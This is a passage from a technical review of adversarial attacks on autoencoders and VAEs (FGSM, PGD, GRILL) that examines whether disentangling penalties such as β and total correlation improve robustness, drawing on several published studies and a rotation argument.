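FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting image to predict the loss at a distance of ε. If the loss curves, the gradient can point the wrong way for some pixels. For example, suppose that near a two-pixel image the loss changes by

$$\delta_1 - 0.2\,\delta_2 + 10\,\delta_1\delta_2.$$

The gradient at the image is (1, −0.2), so with ε = 0.1 FGSM adds (+0.1, −0.1). The linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.12, but the actual gain is 0.02. Adding 0.1 to both pixels would have given a gain of 0.18, nine times as much. FGSM misses this because it sets each pixel's change separately, while the best change to the second pixel depends on the change to the first.

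Gradient masking is a different problem, in which a model is vulnerable but its gradients are too small or misleading to guide an attack. A decoder can cause this by accident if its output passes through a sigmoid, which squeezes each pixel into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at an output of 0.99. With a squared-error loss, nearly black or white pixels therefore contribute very little to the gradient, even though a larger change to the code could flip them.

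Sampling the code can also reverse the gradient's signs, and the gradient is close to zero when the attack starts near a minimum of the reconstruction error. These problems affect some models more than others, because a training penalty can change the gradients FGSM uses.

### Taking several steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates the gradient after each of many small steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x^t))\big).$$

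Here α is the step size, and the clipping projects each pixel back to within ε of its original value and into the valid range. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders* (2023) describes PGD as the earlier basic iterative method with a random start and random restarts.

In the curved example, a PGD step of 0.025 first moves the pixels to (+0.025, −0.025). The gradient there is (0.75, 0.05), so the next step increases the second pixel. After six steps, both pixels reach +0.1 and the attack achieves the full gain of 0.18. Recalculating the gradient corrected the error without a random start.

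More steps don't help when PGD starts on the wrong side of a minimum. Suppose an image's code is 0.98, the fixed-target error is lowest at 1, and the error grows with the squared distance from there. Following the gradient lowers the code. If clipping allows a decrease of only 0.05 but an increase of 0.14, lowering the code as far as possible gives a squared distance of 0.0049, while raising it as far as possible gives 0.0144. PGD with small steps would never cross the minimum to reach the larger error. Several runs from different random starts would probably find it, and the attacker can keep the most damaging result for each image.

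An attacker can reduce the effect of a noisy gradient by averaging the gradient over several draws of the code at each step, or by taking many small steps with a new draw each time. In the earlier example, where one draw gives the correct sign 69% of the time, a single FGSM step moves the pixel an average of 0.38ε in the correct direction. If the true sign stays the same throughout the attack, 100 steps of size ε/10 raise this to about 0.92ε, because most of the errors cancel.

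### FGSM and PGD on the same autoencoder

In 2021, Lo and colleagues ran both attacks on a plain autoencoder used as a novelty detector. The score in the table is the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a larger reconstruction error than a familiar one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that under attack every unfamiliar image got a smaller error than every familiar one.

| Images | ε | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
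|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 25/255 | 0.964 | 0.350 | 0.051 |
| Clothing | 16/255 | 0.892 | 0.469 | 0.088 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 0.550 | 0.186 | 0.034 |
| Industrial objects and textures | 2/255 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.032 |
| Surveillance video | 8/255 | 0.523 | 0.204 | 0.034 |

On clothing, FGSM reduces the detector to roughly chance, while PGD makes it wrong more than nine times out of ten. For a VAE trained on digits, PGD lowered the score from 0.979 to 0.087, but Lo and colleagues report no matching FGSM result. They used the moving-target loss, so these differences in detection may not equal the differences in how far the reconstruction moves.

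Their comparison of seven defences is more useful for judging rankings. On digits, FGSM and PGD put all seven in the same order. On CIFAR-10, the defences in second and third place under FGSM came sixth and seventh under PGD, and the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.07. The method Lo and his colleagues proposed came first under both attacks on all five datasets, usually by a clear margin. The other defences scored within 0.05 of one another on CIFAR-10 under each attack, so small differences under FGSM did not reliably predict the order under PGD.

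The only comparison on VAEs is less controlled. When Kos and colleagues used FGSM with the VAE loss on 100 handwritten digits, none of the VAE's reconstructions changed into another digit, and only two of the VAE-GAN's did. Their optimised version of the output attack changed between 42% and 100% of the VAE-GAN's reconstructions, depending on the original and target digits. Some of this large gap may arise because the FGSM attack had no target and the optimised attack had no fixed ε.

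A small measured effect under PGD can also be misleading. In *Learning from Attacks* (2022), PGD reduced a classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.17% but raised a VAE's loss by at most 16.41%. The perturbations designed for the VAE still visibly changed the colours of its reconstructions. Loss and accuracy are on different scales, and a small percentage increase in loss doesn't mean that the reconstruction was preserved.

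### Layers that hide the gradient

Optimised attacks can also fail to find damaging perturbations. In 2025, Ramanaik and colleagues identified one cause as the vanishing gradients described earlier, which arise in ill-conditioned layers. These layers stretch some directions far more than others. The singular values of a layer's weight matrix measure this stretching, and the condition number is the largest divided by the smallest. Because networks are nonlinear, directions that look harmless near the clean image may still cause damage further away.

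Their attack is called GRILL, short for Gradient Signal Restoration in Ill-Conditioned Layers. It measures how far the perturbation has moved the output of each intermediate layer, $\delta_k$, and the final reconstruction, $\delta^*$. It then maximises

$$\delta^*\sum_k \delta_k.$$

The gradient of this product is

$$\Big(\sum_k\delta_k\Big)\nabla\delta^* + \delta^*\sum_k\nabla\delta_k.$$

If the gradient of $\delta^*$ vanishes during backpropagation through the decoder, the second term can still guide the attack through earlier layers. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of its factors' logarithms, so a 1% increase in the output distance counts as much as a 1% increase in the total distance across layers. In a simple sum, the larger distance could dominate.

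GRILL still needs some initial change to the output, because the whole gradient is zero if $\delta^*$ and its gradient are both exactly zero. A small random start avoids this. Ramanaik and colleagues then use Adam, a common optimiser, and clip each pixel's change to the allowed limit after every step.

They mostly tested universal attacks, in which the same perturbation has to work on every image. For each model, they compared GRILL with the strongest ordinary attack they ran. The ordinary attacks maximised the change in either the code or the reconstruction. DiffAE in the table is an autoencoder whose decoder is a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many steps.

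| Model | Ill-conditioning | Extra damage from GRILL, no defence | Largest extra damage, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Mild | About the same | 78% |
| VAE with total-correlation penalty | Mild | Up to 13% | 35% |
| NVAE | Severe, in many layers | 38% to 57% | 102% |
| DiffAE | Severe, in one layer | 14% to 16% | 15% |

The defence adjusts each code towards more likely values before decoding it, and both attacks in the last column took this into account. GRILL brought no gain in either setting against a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images.

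The results without defenses broadly fit the explanation, since GRILL helped most where the conditioning was worst. The gain on the model with a total-correlation penalty fits less well, and Ramanaik and colleagues take it as a sign that GRILL does more than repair vanishing gradients. They also show that GRILL produces larger gradients than the ordinary attacks, but this is weak evidence by itself because multiplying a loss by a large number would do the same. Removing $\delta^*$ from the product was a better test. It weakened the attack on both NVAE and DiffAE, so adding up the movement in each layer was not enough.

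For NVAE and DiffAE, Ramanaik and colleagues compared GRILL only with latent attacks and confined both to the encoder, because running the decoders took a lot of compute. An output attack might have narrowed GRILL's advantage. They also report that ordinary attacks can do comparable damage at larger perturbation sizes, so the size of that advantage may depend on ε.

The two models with mild ill-conditioning are the most relevant for comparing penalties. Without a defence, the ordinary attacks did about as much damage as GRILL to the β-VAE, but up to 13% less to the model with the total-correlation penalty. An experimenter using only the ordinary attacks could therefore mistake their weakness against that model for an advantage of its penalty.

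### When to trust a ranking by FGSM

A ranking of models by their robustness to FGSM is reliable only if the differences are large and a stronger attack gives the same order. The damage from any attack is a lower bound on the worst damage possible at that ε. A model is therefore vulnerable if FGSM ruins its reconstructions, but if FGSM does little harm, the model may be robust or the attack may have failed.

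If Ganguli and colleagues' similarity scores measure real damage to the reconstructions, their single-step attack shows that the β-VAE is vulnerable, but it doesn't show that IDVAE and Aux-VAE are robust, because PGD might have damaged their reconstructions just as much.

An experimenter could check the ranking by running PGD on every model with the same reconstruction loss and ε, adding steps until the damage stops rising. Forty steps from each of five random starts would take 200 gradient calculations per image, compared with one for FGSM, but a few hundred images would be enough to reveal a large change in the order. The experimenter could also repeat the attack on the code, on the output and with GRILL's product, and keep the worst reconstruction for each image. This would guard against the kind of failure that made DRAW look robust. The tests should cover several training runs of each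 model.

Two further tests can reveal gradient masking. One is to apply perturbations computed for one model to another. If they do more damage than perturbations computed for the second model itself, the second model's gradients are a poor guide for the attack. In Lo and colleagues' surveillance test, FGSM with full access to the autoencoder lowered the score to 0.204, only slightly below the 0.220 from a multi-step attack computed on a different model, while PGD reached 0.034. The other test is to raise ε until it covers the whole pixel range. The attacker can then replace the image with any other, so the reconstruction should change at least as much as it does between two unrelated images. If the attack can't change it that much, its results at small ε can't be used to judge robustness.

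## Experiments that vary the strength of the disentangling penalty

Ganguli and colleagues compared models that differed in disentanglement, but also in supervision, training loss and possibly architecture. An experimenter can avoid most of these other differences by training the same network on the same images, varying only the penalty strength β, and attacking every model in the same way. If a larger β reduces the damage, the penalty is probably responsible, but the experimenter still has to measure disentanglement separately.

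The sweeps on VAEs described here used optimised attacks, while the sweeps with FGSM were on classifiers. Stronger attacks later overturned the most encouraging of the FGSM results.

### Total-correlation penalties on chairs and faces

In *Disentangling Improves VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) varied the penalty weight β in β-TCVAEs. β multiplies only the total correlation, so β = 1 gives an ordinary VAE. They trained the models on pictures of chairs, rendered 3D faces, celebrity photographs and the shapes data of Higgins and colleagues, mostly with β between 1 and 10, using the same architectures as Chen and colleagues.

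For each dataset, they drew ten random pairs of an input and a target image. They ran both the latent attack and the output attack on each pair at 50 different weights on the penalty for changing the input, from about one millionth to about one million. Every model therefore went through 500 attacks of each kind.

They judged robustness mainly by the attacker's final loss, where a higher loss means a less successful attack. Under the latent attack, this loss was about 1,000 times higher for β-TCVAEs than for the ordinary VAE on chairs, and more than ten times higher on 3D faces. Under the output attack, the increase was only about 1.2-fold.

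The gap between the two attacks resembles the earlier result for DRAW, which resisted the latent attack much better than the output attack. But here the output attack was a weak test, because it rarely produced a convincing target image on any model, including the ordinary VAE.

Willetts and colleagues found that the penalised models also resisted an attack that tried to rotate a heart in the shapes data. Disentanglement could have made this attack easier, because the attacker would have to change only one or two dimensions of the code.

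When Willetts and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the chair images, models with β above 1 also recovered the clean image much better than the model with β = 1, at all three noise levels. The team suggests that some of the resistance to attack may come from this general tolerance of noise. That would make the β-TCVAE similar to a denoising autoencoder, which needs no disentanglement.

### Seatbelt-VAE

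A larger penalty made the reconstructions worse, so the team designed a deeper model, Seatbelt-VAE, that could tolerate it. The model has several layers of latent code. The encoder computes the first layer from the image and each later layer from the one before, and the decoder receives all of them. The total-correlation penalty applies only to the top layer, the one furthest from the image. With a single layer, the model is a β-TCVAE.

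Giving the decoder every layer matters for robustness. The team also tested a simpler deep model whose decoder receives only the first layer. An attacker can ignore the upper layers, including the penalised one, and the model was very sensitive to latent attacks whatever its depth or β. A successful attack on a Seatbelt-VAE has to match the target in every layer, and a small error in the first layer can grow in later ones.

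At the largest β and depth, the attacker's loss on chairs and 3D faces rose by a factor of about $10^7$. Either depth or the penalty alone gave relatively low losses. Many attacks on the deepest, most heavily penalised models produced output that still looked like the original input.

The factor of $10^7$ doesn't mean that the attacks did ten million times less damage. Most of the latent attack's loss is a KL divergence, whose size depends on the encoder's noise as well as on how far the attack misses. For two Gaussian codes with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart, the divergence is

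$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the attack misses the target's code by 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 when $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 50 when $\sigma$ is 0.01. A decoder that uses the mean code would produce the same image in both cases. The Seatbelt-VAE's loss also sums the divergences from all its layers, so it has more terms than a single-layer model's loss.

The penalty on the perturbation further complicates the comparison. With a weight of one million, almost any change to the image adds more to the penalty than it takes off the rest of the loss, so the attacker does best by leaving the image almost unchanged. The loss then mostly measures the distance between the codes of the two clean images. An average over all 50 weights includes such attacks.

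Robustness also improved on a measure based on the decoder's output, though by less. The team computed the negative log-likelihood of the target image given the attacked code, which is higher when the output looks less like the target. It roughly doubled over the same range of depth and β.

### Whether the codes were disentangled

Willetts and colleagues dropped the word "disentangling" from the title when they published a revised version in 2021, *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*. In it, they treat β as "just the degree of regularisation imposed" and do not claim that the learned codes are disentangled.

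In an appendix, the team plotted the attacker's loss against the mutual information gap, a disentanglement score proposed by Chen and colleagues, for β-TCVAEs trained on faces and chairs. The models used six values of β from 1 to 10 and codes of 8 or 32 dimensions. The team found no simple correspondence between higher scores and less successful attacks.

This is some of the most relevant evidence on the question, because it compares robustness with measured disentanglement rather than with β. But six values of β and two code sizes give only 12 settings per dataset, so a weak relationship could be hard to see, especially since Locatello and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change a disentanglement score considerably. The attacker's loss also has the scale problems just described. The plot is therefore evidence against a strong, simple link, but it can't exclude a weaker one.

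An experimenter could better test the link between disentanglement and robustness by training many models at the same β with different seeds. Their disentanglement scores would vary while the penalty stayed fixed. If the more disentangled models were also more robust, the penalty couldn't explain the difference.

The Seatbelt-VAE's design gives another reason to doubt that disentanglement provides the protection. Willetts and colleagues left the lower layers free to learn "rich entangled representations", and they couldn't get the model to converge when they penalised the bottom layer or every layer. The top layer had a high mutual information gap, but changing one of its dimensions at a time didn't necessarily alter one recognisable property of the image, and they concluded that existing scores don't directly apply to models with several layers. Their most robust model was therefore entangled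 by design in most of its layers, and possibly in the top layer too.

They offer a different explanation for the penalty's benefit, based on gaps between the codes. The decoder learns only from codes that training images produce, so its output elsewhere is unconstrained. An attacker who pushes a code into an empty region can make it produce a badly wrong image.

Penalising total correlation fills some of these regions. Suppose half of all codes lie near (1, 1) and half near (−1, −1). If the two dimensions were independent, a quarter of the codes would lie near each of the four corners (±1, ±1), so the total correlation is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The model can reduce it to zero by spreading the codes evenly across all four corners. The dimensions are then independent, so the penalty does not push the model to fill the empty space between the corners.

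This explains resistance to untargeted attacks better than resistance to the latent attack the team ran. A latent attack aims for the code of a real target image, where the decoder works normally, so the attacker doesn't need a gap. For that attack, the penalty must also make it harder for a small input change to move the code to its target.

### What a larger β costs

In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 128 latent dimensions on Fashion-MNIST clothing images to measure the drawbacks of a larger β. The KL term limits the average amount of information a code can carry about its image. The last column, calculated for this report from the KL term, converts that limit into the number of equally likely images that could be distinguished by their codes.

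| β | Negative log-likelihood of test images | KL term | Images the code could tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 234.9 | 22.5 | About 6 billion |
| 1 | 233.9 | 15.1 | About 3.6 million |
| 2 | 235.5 | 10.2 | About 27,000 |
| 4 | 239.0 | 6.8 | About 900 |
| 10 | 250.6 | 3.9 | About 50 |

The model with β = 1 fits the test images best, and the fit gets steadily worse as β rises. At β = 10 the latent code can distinguish only about 50 equally likely images, or about five for each of the dataset's ten types of clothing.

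Reconstructions lose less detail under a total-correlation penalty than under the β-VAE penalty. Willetts and colleagues illustrated this with points arranged in a spiral, using β values of 8, 32 and 128. Both penalties made the codes of different points overlap more, but only the β-VAE eventually lost the shape of the data.

β-TCVAEs still lost quality on real images. The team measured the ordinary VAE objective without the extra penalty, and it declined much faster with β for the β-TCVAE than for the Seatbelt-VAE. On celebrity photographs at β = 20, the β-TCVAE lost many of the finer facial features, while a Seatbelt-VAE with four layers preserved people's identities better.

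Batch size also matters, because with small batches the total-correlation penalty behaves much like the penalty in a β-VAE. Willetts and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images. With batches of a few dozen, the same β may produce blurrier reconstructions.

Worse reconstructions could in principle account for the apparent robustness, because a model that can't draw the target can't be made to output it. The team checked this by comparing two distances as β increased. One was from the target to the model's own reconstruction of it, and the other from the target to the output under attack. For a model that always produces the same blank image, the two would be equal. Under latent attacks, the second grew faster than the first, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain the whole effect. Under output attacks the difference was much less clear. (A figure caption in the 2021 version describes the second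 distance as running from the target to the attacked input, but the main text of 2019 refers to the output.)

### Attacks that still succeed at a large β

A model can still be easy to fool even after it becomes harder to attack. Kuzina and colleagues ran 500 targeted attacks on each of their Fashion-MNIST models, pairing each of 50 clothing images with ten targets and limiting the size of the perturbations.

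As β increased, the attack moved the code less from its clean position, as measured by a symmetric KL divergence, so the encoder became more robust by that measure. But the attacked reconstructions were still closer to the target's reconstruction than to the clean one, and the attacker didn't need to distort the input more. Untargeted attacks also continued to succeed at large β.

Encoder noise may explain why the two measures disagree. If the standard deviation doubles and the mean codes stay fixed, the divergence falls to a quarter, but the images decoded from the mean codes don't change. Larger values of β encourage noisier codes, so the divergence can fall even if the reconstruction is no more robust.

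Willetts and colleagues took a large divergence between the attacked code and the target's code as a sign of robustness, whereas Kuzina and colleagues looked for a small divergence between the attacked code and the clean code. Extra encoder noise reduces both divergences, so it makes a model look less robust by the first measure and more robust by the second.

The two groups also used different models, attacks and measures. Kuzina and colleagues varied β in a β-VAE, limited the size of the perturbation and checked whether the attack still worked. Willetts and colleagues varied β in a β-TCVAE, penalized larger perturbations instead of capping them, and measured how much the attack loss grew. A total-correlation penalty could therefore make attacks harder on chairs and faces even if a β-VAE trained on clothing remained vulnerable.

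The 2021 attacks on NVAE test whether depth alone protects a model, since NVAE has many layers of latent code but no disentangling penalty. The attack worked best on the top two levels, where the attacked reconstruction had a structural similarity of 0.65 to the target's reconstruction and only 0.25 to the clean input's reconstruction. The clean and perturbed inputs had a similarity of 0.97. This agrees with Willetts and colleagues' finding that depth does little without the penalty, but it doesn't test the Seatbelt-VAE, which combines depth with the penalty.

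### A middle value of β on celebrity photographs

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found in 2024 that robustness can improve with β and then get worse. They ran the maximum-damage attack described earlier on VAEs trained with β at 1, 5 and 10, using the same four groups of faces. In every group, attacked reconstructions moved less from their clean versions at β = 5 than in the ordinary VAE (β = 1). At β = 10, they moved about as far as in the ordinary VAE.

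The team attributes this to disentanglement, citing Higgins and colleagues' finding that a β set too high or too low gives an entangled code. But they didn't compute a disentanglement score, and they trained only one model for each β, so the rise and fall could also reflect differences between training runs.

At β = 5, the differences between groups shrank, but older women remained the least robust. They were also the smallest group in the training data. Group size doesn't fully explain the differences, though, because men were more robust than women overall even though there were fewer of them.

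The team then used one classifier to predict gender from the attacked reconstructions and another to predict age. The averages below are calculated from their results for the four groups.

| Attacked reconstructions classified correctly | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average of four groups | 68% | 84% | 86% |
| Gender, older women | 58% | 78% | 77% |
| Age, average of four groups | 65% | 83% | 82% |
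| Age, older women | 72% | 77% | 78% |

By these measures, the model with β = 10 is about as robust as the one with β = 5. But it is no better than the ordinary VAE when robustness is measured by the distance between the clean and attacked reconstructions. The attack at β = 10 may be changing many pixels without changing the apparent age or gender of the face. Whether β = 10 is too high therefore depends on what the user needs from the reconstruction.

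The improvement at β = 5 had a drawback, because many attacked reconstructions of older people looked like members of the larger, younger groups. The classifier recognised 54 of the 60 older women as old from their clean reconstructions but only 46 from the attacked ones. For the other groups, the number changed by no more than two. A system that relied on the model to remove perturbations before classifying faces could therefore work well on average and still misjudge older women.

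The higher β doesn't appear to have caused this problem. With the ordinary VAE (β = 1), the number of older women recognised as old fell slightly more, from 53 to 43. The higher β protected the other groups' apparent age much better but did little for older women.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues looked for a cause in the latent space by taking a few older people whose reconstructions appeared to switch groups and plotting each code with its nearest neighbours from every group. The clean reconstructions looked normal. After the attack, the codes of older women lay among those of young women, and the codes of older men lay among those of young men or young women. A small shift was enough to cross from one group to another. These examples illustrate how switching can happen, but they were selected because they had switched, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

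### Attacking the code directly

By contrast, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) reports that β-TCVAEs tested on handwritten digits become less robust as β increases. The attacker in this study changes the latent code that the encoder outputs, not the input image.

This could happen when someone tampers with codes on their way from a sender to a receiver. The attack takes ten gradient steps to search for a nearby code that the decoder turns into an all-black image, and it limits how far the code can move. The table uses the study's area measure, described earlier, where a larger area means more robustness. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is squared error on a logarithmic scale.

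| β | Area by LPIPS | Area by SSIM | Area by PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0209 | 0.0843 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.0208 | 0.0848 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.0203 | 0.0833 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.0196 | 0.0813 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.0179 | 0.0744 | 0.79 |

The trend is small up to β = 10, and β = 5 is slightly more robust than β = 1 by both SSIM and PSNR. Most of the decline occurs between β = 10 and β = 50, beyond the range in which Willetts and colleagues ran most of their attacks. On a fourth measure, which compares the statistics of whole sets of images, β = 10 was the least robust and β = 50 was almost as good as β = 1.

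The study describes this as a possible trade-off between robustness and disentanglement. But as with the celebrity photographs, it varies β without measuring how disentangled the codes are, so it shows at most a trade-off between robustness and the strength of the penalty. The all-black target is also unusual for handwritten digits, which are mostly black already, so the attack mainly tests how easily the decoder can be made to erase a few white strokes.

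A model can be more robust to attacks on the input but less robust to attacks on the code. An input attack has to pass through the encoder, which may hardly respond to the perturbation. An attack on the code skips the encoder and tests only the decoder. The study cites the finding that a larger β protects β-TCVAEs against perturbed inputs, and examines whether it also protects them against attacks on the code.

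The scale of the code also affects how much damage an attack on the code does. In the two-pixel autoencoder from earlier, halving the encoder's weights and doubling the decoder's leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so an attack on the input does the same damage as before. But an attacker who can move the code by 0.1 now shifts the reconstruction by 0.2 instead of 0.1.

Willetts and colleagues point out that penalising total correlation in a β-TCVAE doesn't fix the scale of the code. If the codes become more tightly packed as β rises, a latent-space perturbation of fixed size is a stronger attack. Measuring the perturbation relative to the spread of each model's codes would remove this effect.

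Willetts and colleagues also found in 2019 that raising β from 1 to 10 reduced the norm of the decoder's weights by 7% to 19% and increased the norm of the encoder's weights by 5% to 74%. Smaller decoder weights suggest that the output is less sensitive to the code, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 result. But weight size is only a loose guide to a deep network's sensitivity, and the two studies used different images.

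In the 2023 study, versions of the VAEs that don't sample their codes were slightly more robust to attacks on the code than those that do. On handwritten digits, the area by SSIM was about 0.20 without sampling and 0.18 with it, while on celebrity photographs the difference was less than 0.001. The advantage is surprising, since sampling trains the decoder on slightly altered codes. It may again reflect a difference in the scale of the codes.

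### A similar β in classifiers

FGSM was part of an earlier sweep on classifiers. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, trained a network to encode an image as a Gaussian code and predict its label $y$ from that code. The training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[-\log p(y|z)] + \beta\,D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)),$$

where $r(z)$ is a standard Gaussian. Replacing the label with the image gives the β-VAE loss. Useful values of β are much smaller here, around 0.001 to 0.1, partly because predicting one of ten labels involves far less information than rebuilding an image.

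Alemi and colleagues reported that the penalty made the classifier significantly more robust to adversarial inputs. They reasoned that the encoder maps each image to a distribution of codes rather than a single code, so a small, peculiar change to the input is less likely to affect the output. At β = 0.001, the penalty also lowered the error rate on clean handwritten digits to 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the ordinary network.

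Willetts and colleagues (2019) cited work by Alemi and colleagues as evidence that a disentangled layer makes a classifier more robust. But Alemi and colleagues varied how much information the code could carry, and their argument is about compression and noise. A compressed code is not necessarily disentangled, because it can mix several factors in each dimension.

Five years later, Alemi helped test the claim again in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021). The team trained ten classifiers on handwritten digits for each value of β. Under FGSM, the penalty again made the classifiers much more robust than the ordinary network, though the best β was 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the original experiment.

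Some of the penalised models stayed above 10% accuracy under FGSM when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker with this limit can turn every image into the same plain grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on ten digits. FGSM left these models above that level, so their gradients did not lead it to the most damaging perturbation.

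The team then ran a 40-step PGD attack at ε = 0.2 on the models with β = 0.01. With enough random restarts, it reduced their accuracy to zero. The models had appeared robust to FGSM because their gradients were hard to follow.

On small colour photographs, the team tested a related model that compares each code with a typical code for its class. They found the same problem even in ordinary networks. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a single start, some undefended networks were more accurate than a published adversarially trained network, which had an accuracy of 45.8%. A stronger set of attacks reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to zero.

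Some penalised models kept a little of their accuracy under the stronger attacks, with the best reaching 15.8%. Results varied widely between random seeds, and Korshunova and colleagues couldn't determine why. They consider the evidence inconclusive on whether the penalty gives any real protection.

They also built a small example in which compression should help. Each input has two features. The sign of the first always gives the correct label, and its size is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The sign of the second is correct 90% of the time, and its size never exceeds 1. An attacker who can change each feature by 1 can always flip the sign of the second but can flip the sign of the first only 10% of the time. A classifier that used just the first feature would keep 90% accuracy under this attack.

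The first feature supplies the one bit of information needed to predict the label, but the trained classifier used both features, so the attacker could fool it by changing the second. The team suggests several possible causes, including the approximations in the training loss. Limiting how much information a network uses doesn't guarantee that it keeps the part hardest to change.

The same thing could happen in an FGSM sweep of β-VAEs, which have the same kind of noisy, penalised code. Camuto and colleagues reported that a larger β improves robustness, but Kuzina and colleagues disputed this using different measures. Korshunova and colleagues note the disagreement and call for more careful testing before anyone claims robustness.

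### Sweeps and scores compared

More recent work has covered parts of the question separately. In 2025, Ganguli and colleagues trained β-VAEs on galaxy data with four values of β but described attack results for only one β-VAE. In 2026, Lang and colleagues scored β-VAEs under many settings but did not attack them. Researchers could combine the two approaches with few new methods by training models with several penalties and seeds, scoring each model's disentanglement, and running the same strong attack on all of them.

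Of the experiments in the table, only the one by Willetts and colleagues compared a disentanglement score with robustness.

| Study | Attack | What varied | Disentanglement measured? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willetts and colleagues, 2019 and 2021 | Optimised latent and output attacks on the input | β in β-TCVAEs; β and depth in Seatbelt-VAEs | Yes, by mutual information gap | Attack loss rose with β, mostly under latent attacks, but had no simple relation to the score |
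| Kuzina and colleagues, 2021 | Optimised attacks on the input, with limited perturbation | β from 0.5 to 10 in β-VAEs; attacked levels in NVAE | No | Codes moved less as β rose, but attacks on reconstructions still succeeded |
| Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, 2024 | Optimised untargeted attack on the input | β at 1, 5 and 10 in β-VAEs | No | Reconstructions moved least at β = 5; older women remained the least robust |
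| *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, 2023 | Ten-step PGD on the latent code | β from 1 to 50 in β-TCVAEs | No | Robustness fell at large β on most measures |
| Alemi and colleagues, 2016 | Gradient-sign and other attacks on a classifier's input | β in an information bottleneck | No | The penalty appeared to make the classifier more robust |
| Korshunova and colleagues, 2021 | FGSM, PGD with restarts and stronger combined attacks on a classifier's input | β, or a similar weight, in two kinds of bottleneck | No | Gains under FGSM on digits disappeared under PGD with restarts; results on photographs were inconclusive |

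## Mathematical results on what makes a reconstruction stable

Raising β changes the noise in the code, the sharpness of the reconstructions and sometimes the disentanglement score, so a sweep over β can't show which change makes a model more robust. A short mathematical argument isolates disentanglement by changing the score while keeping every reconstruction the same.

### Rotating the latent code

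Take a trained VAE whose encoder gives the mean code $\mu(x)$ and whose decoder is $g$. Choose a rotation $R$ of the latent space, apply it to every code, and have the decoder undo it before decoding:

$$\mu'(x) = R\,\mu(x), \qquad g'(z) = g(R^\top z).$$

The transpose of a rotation is its inverse, so $g'(\mu'(x)) = g(R^\top R\,\mu(x)) = g(\mu(x))$. The two models therefore return the same mean reconstruction for every input, clean or perturbed. Their reconstructions also have the same gradients with respect to the input, so FGSM computes the same perturbation for both from any loss that compares images, and their SSIM curves coincide. PGD on the output also gives the same result for both models, as does an attack on the distance between mean codes, because a rotation preserves distances.

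The disentanglement score does change. As an illustration (this is a calculation, not a published result), suppose the data has two independent factors of equal variance and each latent dimension equals one of them. Each factor then has a correlation of 1 with its own dimension and 0 with the other, so the linear disentanglement score (LDS) that Ganguli and colleagues use is 1. Rotating the code by 45° gives

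$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

This is the sum-and-difference code from earlier, and it lowers LDS from 1 to 0.5 and SAP from 1 to 0. All four correlations now have the same size, $1/\sqrt2$, so LDS can't fall further with two dimensions.

If the two factors are a heart's horizontal and vertical position, a heart with code (0.8, 0.2) in the first model has code (0.42, 0.71) in the rotated model. The rotated model's decoder turns this back into (0.8, 0.2) and draws the same picture. An attack that moves the first model's horizontal dimension by 0.1 moves both dimensions of the rotated code by 0.07, so both models draw the attacked heart in the same place.

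Total correlation can change too, unless the factors are Gaussian. If their values are spread evenly over a range, as in the galaxy images, the total correlation of the mean codes rises from 0 to about 0.31, again without affecting the reconstructions.

The rotated model can use a standard architecture, because encoders typically end with a linear layer and decoders start with one, so the rotation only changes the weights in those two layers. The argument also works for any invertible transformation that the decoder undoes, including the nonlinear ones in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, though these can change the distances between codes and so the outcome of a latent attack.

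For every disentangled model, there is therefore an entangled one whose mean reconstructions are exactly as stable. If disentangled models are more robust in practice, something about them other than disentanglement must be responsible.

### Noise, the KL term and the choice of rotation

The argument covers sampled codes only if the noise is the same size in every dimension. Suppose the encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in one dimension and 0.5 in the other. Rotating this noise by 45° gives both dimensions a variance of 0.13 and a correlation of −0.92, but a standard encoder adds noise to each dimension independently, so it can't produce this correlation. If it keeps the variances and drops the correlation, undoing the rotation leaves a standard deviation of 0.36 in both original dimensions. The first dimension then has more than three times as much noise as before, so the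 sampled reconstructions differ even though the mean reconstructions agree.

An attack on the full training loss can also differ between the two models. With a standard Gaussian prior, the part of the KL term that depends on the mean code is $\tfrac12\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, which a rotation doesn't change. The part that depends on the noise falls by about 0.96 in this example. If the noise varies from image to image, the gradient of this part may also change, which may change the signs in the FGSM perturbation. In Aux-VAE, the part that depends on the mean would change too, because the prior ties particular dimensions to particular factors.

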